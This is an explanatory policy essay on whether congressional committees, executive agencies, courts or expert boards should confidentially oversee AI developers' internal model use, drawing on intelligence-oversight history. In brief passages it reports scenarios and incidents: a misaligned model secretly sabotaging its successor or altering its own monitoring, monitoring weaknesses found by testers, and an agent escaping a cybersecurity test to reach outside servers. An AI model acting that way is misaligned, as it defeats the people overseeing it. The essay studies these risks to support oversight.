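# Who should oversee secret AI development: legislators, executive officials, judges or expert boards

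## What a secret AI overseer would watch, and how to compare the candidates

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI models, including to do further AI research. The leading American developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all use models this way. Staff may work with a new model for months before customers get it, and some models never reach customers. Outsiders see little of this work. One proposed remedy is a cleared overseer, a person or body that may examine confidential AI work on condition of keeping it secret, as some members of Congress and some judges already do for the intelligence agencies. Supporters disagree about who should hold the post, and the main candidates in the United States are committees of Congress, executive agencies, a special court and an independent board of experts.

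### What internal deployment involves

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. The report gathers the little public evidence on how long this phase lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and finished a speech generator called Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024.

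Read strictly, that definition excludes a model that a company both sells and uses for its own most sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. The broader definition suits an overseer better, since much of the danger comes from what a model can access.

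A model used inside the company can have broad access. Engineers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists other things an internal system may be allowed to do, such as read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Stix and colleagues add that, unless the company sets limits beforehand, a system might even have permission to alter its own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or the tools that monitor it. In one of their two main scenarios, a model that secretly pursues its own goals helps build its successor and plants flaws in it. In the other, a small group of insiders gains capabilities that nobody outside knows about and uses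 them to take power. Stix and colleagues were describing what could happen, and in April 2025 they had no public evidence of which permissions companies actually grant.

The gap between private and public models has since been openly disputed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models caused serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping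 a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the incidents likewise show that withholding a model from the public removes only some of the risk.

### Why outsiders learn so little

Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests, journalists' reporting and rivals' analysis. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces none of this evidence, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. There may not even be a launch date to ask about, because a system can gradually go from an experiment to something the company relies on daily, while engineers retrain it, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single change was big enough to trigger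 a report.

Some laws cover companies' internal use of AI models, but they rely on the companies' own reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in late 2025, require large developers to send state officials a confidential quarterly summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Both acts also call for a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" for internal purposes, but neither defines "extensively." Officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either act for verifying them.

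A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have given officials deeper access by letting them demand code, training data and model weights. But its ban on noncompliant deployment would have applied only once a model left the developer's custody, and officials could have demanded material only from companies they already knew to be covered. They would have needed information about a purely internal system to learn that they could demand it. The executive order of June 2026 also ties oversight to release. *Five questions the US government should answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the order as providing up to thirty days of government access before a model is released.

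### Why confidential oversight, and not publication

Developers can safely publish only some of the information about their secret AI work. Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer could disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and find details in each category that could do harm if made public. If a company revealed how much of its computing power goes to internal models, rivals would learn its research strategy and might speed up their own work. A precise description of its monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers') evade it. Publishing the full weights would give everyone the model itself. Charnock and colleagues and Stix and colleagues both propose giving the public a high-level account and giving the sensitive detail to government agencies or trusted outside reviewers.

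A skeptic can object that companies will use this argument to hide whatever embarrasses them. Charnock and colleagues partly concede the point, since several of the harms they list are to a developer's reputation. Perhaps the best argument for a cleared overseer is that it could read the redacted passages and tell whether they were removed to prevent theft or to avoid bad press, which outsiders can't do.

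If companies publish nothing, or only their own conclusions, each company is left to judge itself. A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how that can go wrong. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. An ordinary reader could not have checked all of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR also had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

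Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can later be used against them. That holds only if somebody eventually compares the report with the facts. They also note that a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. A reviewer who promises confidentiality may get franker answers.

Companies have shown that they can accept such an arrangement. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But no law required the four to join, and a company with more to hide could have declined.

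### Where the intelligence model came from

Until the mid-1970s, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, subcommittees of the two Armed Services committees nominally oversaw the CIA, and many people thought them too close to the agency to be objective. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists. A month later, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Senator Frank Church led the inquiry.

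The Church Committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee exposed two National Security Agency programs, SHAMROCK and MINARET, that monitored wire communications to and from the United States. It also documented COINTELPRO, an FBI program to disrupt and discredit political groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King Jr. In its final report of April 1976, the committee made 96 recommendations. It concluded that the abuses had happened primarily because nobody had applied the constitutional checks meant to prevent them, and it blamed no single party or president.

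New overseers followed in each branch of government. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Gibson recounts that President Gerald Ford created the Intelligence Oversight Board within the executive branch. After the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created the FISA court, whose judges rule in secret on surveillance requests.

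The expert board came later. *Accountability*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), traces the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programs, to a 2007 law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. So the system that AI proposals borrow from developed piecemeal over three decades, in response to separate failures.

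### Where the analogy fails

An AI overseer would watch private companies that hold trade secrets, whereas intelligence overseers watch government agencies that hold classified information. This difference changes the legal position in several ways.

An overseer first needs access to information. The National Security Act obliges the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the congressional committees "fully and currently informed." Congress also authorizes and funds the agencies' activities, so an agency that withholds information risks its budget. AI companies have no comparable duty to Congress and raise their money elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave a House committee's staff classified briefings in April 2026, which a committee aide called "proactive engagement." A company that volunteers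 a briefing can decide what goes into it. A standing right of access would probably require a new statute, and companies could contest demands made under it in court in ways that agencies cannot.

Security clearances are also a poor fit. As a rule, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's training method may be as dangerous as a weapons design and still be unclassified, so a clearance alone doesn't give an overseer access to the company's files or a duty to keep them secret. Someone who leaks national defense information can face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets faces at most one year under the Trade Secrets Act, along with loss of the job, and an outside expert who breaks a nondisclosure agreement mostly risks a lawsuit. A company could also lose its lead if its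 secrets leaked to a competitor, a risk that spy agencies don't face in the same sense.

Overseeing AI companies also has a different purpose from overseeing intelligence agencies. The critical question in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) was how to maintain people's fundamental liberties while the government works to protect their security. An executive watchdog for intelligence agencies belongs to the same branch as the agencies it watches. The executive starts out as an outsider to AI companies, which makes it a more natural overseer of them than of the CIA. But it has a different conflict of interest, because the government also wants to use the companies' models and may want them to advance quickly.

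### The jobs an overseer may have

People who call for "oversight" can mean quite different powers. Intelligence law offers an example of each.

| Job | What the overseer may do | Example from intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Receive reports and briefings | Agency heads report to the congressional intelligence committees |
| Investigating | Demand documents, question staff, inspect systems | The Church Committee's inquiry |
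| Advising | Recommend changes that others may reject | PCLOB's reviews of counterterrorism programs |
| Approving in advance | Permit or refuse work before it begins | The FISA court's rulings on surveillance requests |
| Ordering a halt | Stop work already under way | Congress's power to cut off a program's money |

An overseer can require its approval before work starts (prior approval) or review work already under way or finished (after-the-fact review). Prior approval protects better against irreversible harm, but it needs a definite starting point, which internal models often lack. A law would have to define what triggers the approval requirement, such as a set amount of training compute or the first time a model gains permission to change the company's own code.

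One body need not do every job. Stix and colleagues propose that each company set up a board to decide whether a system may be used internally at all. Independent experts would staff the board, or government officials once national security is at stake. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, courts review the restriction and Congress override it. A body that suits one of these jobs may be poorly suited to another, so candidates must be compared on the same job.

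### Four tests

*AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School study (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), rated four kinds of public oversight body on six criteria, such as expertise, stability and responsiveness, and found that none did well on all six. Confidential oversight calls for somewhat different criteria: democratic accountability, technical competence, independence and speed. These are easier to apply as questions that a reader could answer from a statute, a staff list or a calendar.

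Accountability depends on who can replace the overseer and whether voters can learn enough to want a replacement. Statutes usually specify who can replace the overseer. Informing voters is harder when the work is secret, and an elected overseer whose performance nobody can see is accountable mainly in name. Voters therefore need a public record of how many reviews the overseer carried out, how often it objected, and whether the company complied. The Church Committee kept the public informed by holding a few hearings, on carefully chosen cases, on national television, while holding most behind closed doors.

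An overseer's competence depends on whether it has people who can check a technical claim. Suppose a company says that its model cannot evade the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues argue that to test this, evaluators need enough time, access to the model's written reasoning, and the ability to retrain the model and give it extra tools. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An overseer with nobody who can do such work, and no right to borrow someone who can, has to trust the company's claim.

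An overseer's independence from a company or the White House depends on who appoints it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. A board that a company appoints may lose its authority if the company can disband or overrule it, a weakness that Stix and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal. An agency's place on a formal organization chart may also fail to show who else it is asked to report to. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an office of the White House recently asked officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, to report to it informally.

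Speed is the number of days from notice to decision, and it can be judged against the developers' own pace. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behavior before wide internal use. An overseer with a thirty-day review would either delay such a model by a month or examine it when staff already rely on it. This measure leaves out the wait for notice. If the overseer learns of new models only from quarterly summaries, a model could be in use for nearly three months before review begins.

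## The case for legislators: cleared congressional committees

Voters can dismiss members of Congress, but not an agency head, a judge or a member of an expert board. A committee that finds a gap in the law can also write a bill to close it, while agencies, courts and boards have the powers that Congress gave them. Committees have handled some of the government's most closely held secrets since the 1940s, so there is a long, though mixed, record by which to judge them.

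### Powers over companies

Congressional committees can subpoena a private company's documents and staff. Federal law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties, but largely exempts executive officials acting in their official capacity. The Senate used this power against Backpage, a classified-advertising website that it suspected of facilitating sex trafficking. A subcommittee issued the subpoena in October 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 the next March to go to court, in August a judge ordered Backpage to comply, and the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. A determined Senate can therefore get a company's internal records, but a company that resists can delay for most of a year, long enough for an AI developer to replace the model in question.

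Congress has also stopped secret programs by refusing to pay for them, as it did in 1976 with the CIA's support for rebels in Angola. AI companies don't depend on appropriations, so Congress would have less leverage over them. But it could forbid federal agencies to buy AI from a developer that refused to open its records. It also sets the budgets of CAISI and any other agency that tests models.

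Lawmaking is slower. When President Trump signed his executive order on AI in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained that it reused old ideas. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), some of them had been in each of the last three annual intelligence bills the committee passed. A specialized committee can evidently draft policy well before an administration adopts it, but a bill that passes in committee is still far from becoming law.

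The opposition party's presence on a committee may matter more than any formal power. An agency head answers to a president, who may be on good terms with the AI companies, but opposition members gain if they can show that the administration overlooked a danger. On the Senate intelligence committee, the majority holds only one more seat than the minority, and the vice chair, who always comes from the minority, presides when the chair is away. But a subpoena normally needs the chair's agreement or a majority vote, so the members with the best reason to investigate often cannot compel anyone to answer.

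### How the intelligence committees handle secrets

The Senate and House intelligence committees are the usual model for a cleared AI committee. Both reserve seats for members of the committees on appropriations, the armed forces, foreign affairs and the judiciary, so that each of those committees has a member who knows the secrets.

To keep the committees "fully and currently informed", agencies must report finished operations, significant activities they are still planning, significant failures and illegal conduct. But under the National Security Act, an agency does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity. Members who get early notice can only object, ask questions or threaten the agency's budget. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to tell a named committee about a powerful internal model before staff start to rely on it, without making the company wait for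 a vote.

Administrations share some secrets with only a few members of Congress. A covert action is an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. If the president decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, the administration may report a covert action only to the Gang of Eight, meaning the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on both intelligence committees. Since 2010 the president has had to explain the restriction in writing and give the other committee members a general description of what the eight have heard. Administrations have also briefed only a handful of members on programs that were not covert actions, though the law does not clearly permit this.

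Members need no security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified information. Their staff need a clearance and permission to attend each briefing. Both committees do most of their work in closed session, in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping.

Representatives swear an oath not to disclose classified information, and the Senate can expel a member who reveals its confidential business. Either intelligence committee may vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide the matter. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, and President Trump did not object. But the Constitution protects members from legal action over anything they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of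 the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

An AI company would have good reason to worry about this protection. If a member read its training methods aloud at a hearing, the company could not sue, and its rivals would have the methods for good. Congress could reduce the risk by having staff inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises and leave with only their conclusions.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

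Congress has overseen a secret technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons and nuclear power under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal wrote that Congress had to deal with a vital security program that needed secrecy, depended on obscure technical data at the frontier of science, and had to move fast. Much the same could be said of frontier AI.

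The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's unusual powers. It had sole jurisdiction over bills on atomic energy, and it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to the floor. When the two chambers passed different versions of a bill, the committee's own members reconciled them. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," a phrase now used in intelligence law. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work.

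Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more access to nuclear secrets than other members of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the atomic energy committee in 1971.

The committee also had more freedom than most to hire. It averaged about 20 staff when the law allowed most standing committees four professionals and six clerks, and it could set its staff's pay and borrow the AEC's personnel and facilities. A committee on AI would need similar freedom, since it would have to recruit people whom the developers pay far more than Congress normally does.

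From 1951 the committee had something close to a power of prior approval. Before the AEC could share restricted data with another country, for example, it had to submit the plan to the committee and wait thirty days, during which Congress could block it. Later laws extended this requirement to other kinds of decisions. The committee seldom had to use this "legislative veto," because the AEC usually consulted it in advance. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule executive action without passing a law. A modern statute could still require notice and a waiting period, which would give members time to ask questions or pass a bill. However, a committee could no longer refuse permission by its own vote.

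This access came with a shared enthusiasm for the technology. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's essential feature was its "positive sense of mission" to develop nuclear power. The committee often pressed a cautious AEC to expand its programs. One member, Representative Craig Hosmer, said in 1960 that he sometimes could not tell which policy decisions were the committee's and which were the AEC's. Symington was shocked by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program, had over the committee.

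The arrangement lost support in the 1970s as more people began to worry about reactor safety and nuclear proliferation. Critics objected that the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Congress abolished the committee in August 1977.

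Politicians have nonetheless kept returning to the model. Senator Mike Mansfield cited it in two speeches calling for a joint committee on intelligence, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (2005), a declassified note. The 9/11 Commission recommended the model again in 2004, but the Senate did not include it in the reforms adopted that October.

For AI, the joint committee shows that legislators can acquire real expertise in a secret technology if they have a clear right to information, enough staff and years on the same committee. This took time, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the committee was relatively passive for its first three years. The committee also had power over the AEC that no committee has over a private company, because the AEC needed the committee's bills to get money and the committee's senators held the hearings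 on the president's nominees to run the agency. An AI committee could also adopt a mission of its own, such as staying ahead of China. Members who came to see every delay as helping a rival would be poor judges of whether a company should pause.

### What has gone wrong

In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about a National Security Agency (NSA) program that eavesdropped on international communications without warrants. He had held the post since January, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the program that day. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, saying, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (quoted in Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*). He explained that he was neither a technician nor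 an attorney, and that the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel on his own. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he wrote the letter by hand because he could not show the information to his staff or put it on his office computer.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had exposed the program. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by the letter, and that Rockefeller had never objected in their briefings and had other tools available, The Washington Times reported. Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller wrote it only to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*. Whatever his motives, the restriction Rockefeller complained of was real. The journalist James Risen, in a passage that the digital-rights group EFF quotes, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

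The same restriction would do more harm with AI. A lawyer could at least have told Rockefeller whether warrantless eavesdropping was legal. Checking a company's claims about a model requires test results and often new tests, and eight leaders would get neither from an oral briefing.

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that the trouble begins with Congress, whose members gain little at election time from overseeing intelligence. Few organized groups press them to do it, the work brings few visible benefits to their districts, and secrecy keeps them from telling voters what they achieved. Congress has also limited its own capacity for oversight. The House restricts how long a member may serve on its intelligence committee, so members tend to leave about when they have learned the subject. The committees that authorize intelligence programs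 also do not control the final appropriations.

Zegart's argument only partly fits AI. Voters care about AI as they seldom do about satellites or intercepts, and a member can win attention by criticizing an AI company in public. But a senator who spends forty hours reading a confidential safety assessment and finds it sound has nothing to show voters. Organized interests, which Zegart found absent in intelligence, are present in AI but mostly on one side, because AI companies have far more money for lobbying than any group that wants closer scrutiny.

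The Senate's study of CIA interrogation is the best evidence of what determined committee staff can do. The CIA began using harsh methods on detainees in 2002. It told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee only after it had used them, and the rest of the committee in September 2006, hours before President Bush made the program public. In 2009 the committee opened a full investigation. Its staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. The report concluded that the methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House.

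The investigation was also slow and bitterly contested. Committee Republicans withdrew early. The staff worked on computers in a building that the CIA provided, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's side of the network. The committee published a summary in December 2014, nearly six years after President Obama ended the program, and most of the full report is still secret. The review was very thorough, but it came too late to stop the program. It also depended on records that the CIA had kept, and an AI company might not have comparable records if it had no legal duty to preserve logs from its internal models.

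### Technical help for legislators

Supporters of legislative oversight reply that these are problems of staffing and rules, which Congress can change. A statute could entitle named technical staff to attend every restricted AI briefing, so that no member would again be in Rockefeller's position. It could also guarantee that both parties have such staff. Neither change would require briefing more members.

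*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), first published in Lawfare, proposes a Congressional AI Research Office. The office would have permanent technical experts, with separate majority and minority staffs and some nonpartisan employees. The majority would get more money, but protections for the minority would keep a core of experts in place when control of Congress changed. Some staff would hold security clearances and work on secure computers. O'Keefe expects them to run some tests themselves but to depend heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive branch, so they would need enough skill to find flaws in other people's results. He does not want Congress to rely on CAISSI alone, because it is part of the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to check.

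Congress once had a somewhat similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to advise it on new technologies and stopped funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over part of the work in 2019 with a dedicated science and technology team. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the team grew from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office. He doubts that such offices can attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks they could hire people who know far more than the average legislator.

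These offices would need a legal right of access as well as expertise. The GAO has a general right to federal agencies' records but only limited rights to a private company's, and it has met resistance even inside the government. The Congressional Research Service (2007) listed proposals, some of them already old, to clarify and expand the GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies, particularly the CIA. If an agency that Congress funds can resist auditors, a private developer will too unless a statute requires it to give them access.

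Investigators can alert Congress to dangers in AI products that anyone can use. Government watchdogs recently asked the four most-used AI platforms for plans for a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced them. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee began preparing hearings in response, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Nobody could repeat this test on an internal model without the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

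Senators are behind even on public AI tools. McDaniel (2026) found in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced systems at the center of the safety debate.

### What Congress could see of AI in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave House committee staff classified briefings in April 2026, and the meetings that followed were also voluntary. In late July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, arranged to meet Senator Warner. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's servers. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plans but would not give the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

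The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reported that Huang's meeting took place on July 28 and dealt with open-source models. Less is known about Altman's meeting. An OpenAI executive said beforehand that part of Altman's Washington visit would focus on the company's new models and how they would affect work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Nothing public shows whether Warner learned anything about OpenAI's unreleased systems.

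A week later, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which officials evaluate frontier models, what legal authority they use to restrict those models, and how a company can contest a restriction. The full letter, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), set a 30-day deadline and invited a classified annex. Warner had to ask who was making the decisions about AI even though, as vice chair of the intelligence committee, he belongs to the Gang of Eight and is briefed on some of the government's most restricted secrets.

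The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 14, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the framework, technology exports to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) noted that his statement did not give a date for the briefing or say which officials would attend.

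There is no public sign that the briefing took place. That is weak evidence that it didn't, but senators tend to talk about such events. The day after about 70 of them attended a classified AI briefing in July 2023, Schumer called it a "candid, wake up call," according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*.

In October two Democratic senators wrote to officials again, this time about the industry's influence on the framework. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the administration still had not released it. No answer to this letter or to Warner's appears to have been published, although officials could have sent a classified reply. Some Republicans were asking questions too. Senator Todd Young urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to set up formal talks between the National Security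 Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

Most of these requests went to the administration rather than the companies, so members were asking another overseer for secondhand information about the work. They also could not compel answers, because the senators who wrote most of the letters were in the minority.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill to create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it, objecting that it gave the board and the department too much authority. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson would not commit to any legislation after lunch with AI executives at the White House that day.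 Broader bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Members had somewhat more to show by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration and that Huang had faced hostile questions at a series of hearings. In June he had declined to testify at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, and he later dined privately with Republican senators, which the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) criticized. Political pressure may have changed his mind, but only after half a year.

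These events involved the Senate's committees on intelligence, banking, commerce and homeland security. None of them has clear responsibility for what happens inside an AI company, so a company can choose to brief whichever is friendliest. The joint committee of 1946 avoided that problem because Congress gave it sole jurisdiction. Before Congress could do the same for AI, four committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction.

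### Approving AI deployments by law

O'Keefe's article also makes a much bolder proposal, that Congress itself decide whether the executive branch may use particular AI systems. Its premise is that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have consciences and careers and can go to prison for breaking the law. AI systems that replaced them could be perfectly obedient and do the work of whole departments. O'Keefe concludes that Congress should examine such systems much as the Senate examines nominees for high office.

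Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases," government functions in which abuse would threaten the constitutional order. Candidates include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. A statute would then ban AI in those functions by default, with standing exceptions for narrow, low-risk systems and for testing and development. To use any other system in those functions, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, permitted users and test results. After negotiation, Congress would approve the deployment by ordinary law, perhaps with an expiry date. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

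O'Keefe concedes that this asks a lot of an unpopular and gridlocked Congress. He replies that an executive branch transformed by AI would be more dangerous without such a check, and that legislators already make detailed decisions about military procurement. Because each approval would be a statute, the scheme also avoids the constitutional defect that ended the joint committee's veto.

The proposal covers private companies only as government vendors, so it does not apply to their internal use of their own models. Its exception for testing and development would exempt nearly everything an AI company does with an unreleased model. Congress could probably extend the proposal to internal use under its power to regulate interstate commerce, but it would have to drop that exception and define which internal uses need approval, such as letting a model direct the training of its successor.

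Congress would be poorly suited to authorizing each internal model through a separate act. Developers change their systems from week to week, while a bill has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Members would also be granting permissions to named competitors, each of which could lobby for itself and against its rivals. In the early nineteenth century, American businesses often needed a special act of the state legislature to incorporate. States gradually replaced these acts with general laws, partly because special charters encouraged favoritism and corruption. Congress could more plausibly write a general rule for AI companies, name the body that applies it, and require that body to report every exception to a cleared committee.

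## The case for executive officials: agencies and the White House

Someone has to apply Congress's rules for secret AI work from week to week, and Congress usually gives that kind of job to an executive agency. Agencies already employ engineers with security clearances, run secure laboratories and inspect private companies. They can start work as soon as the president signs an order, and the president answers to voters. President Trump tried a version of this approach with an executive order on AI in June 2026, so there are now six months of evidence about how it works.

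### What agencies can already do

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in *The Federalist* No. 70, published in 1788. He wrote that one person can act with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group, and that the public can tell more easily whom to blame when one person is in charge. A president who learns of a dangerous AI model cannot blame colleagues for doing nothing, as a member of Congress could.

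The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computer networks and protects the government's own, so its staff can judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers for classified work on nuclear weapons. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to run the AI testing program in their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Any developer whose systems exceeded a set level of computing power would have had to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

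Agencies also have long experience inside private companies. Federal examiners work full time in the largest American banks, read internal records that shareholders never see, and keep their findings confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants. The government would therefore have precedents for placing cleared overseers inside a private company. But overseers with this access can still fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, examiners had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

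Presidents can sometimes act without a new law. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to make AI companies tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The duty applied while a model was still in training. Critics argued that the act did not authorize this. It was the only federal reporting rule that covered unreleased models, and it lasted about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

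### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his own order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Most of it is about defending computer networks, but Section 3, which covers new AI models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary program.

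The test is a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA director decides which models pass it and become "covered frontier models." The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company may never see its model's result.

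Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can decline to join the program but can't refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order provides no appeal, and under its final section, it creates no right that a party could enforce against the government in court. The label alone imposes no duties on a company, but if a later law or contract attached some to it, the lack of an appeal would matter a great deal.

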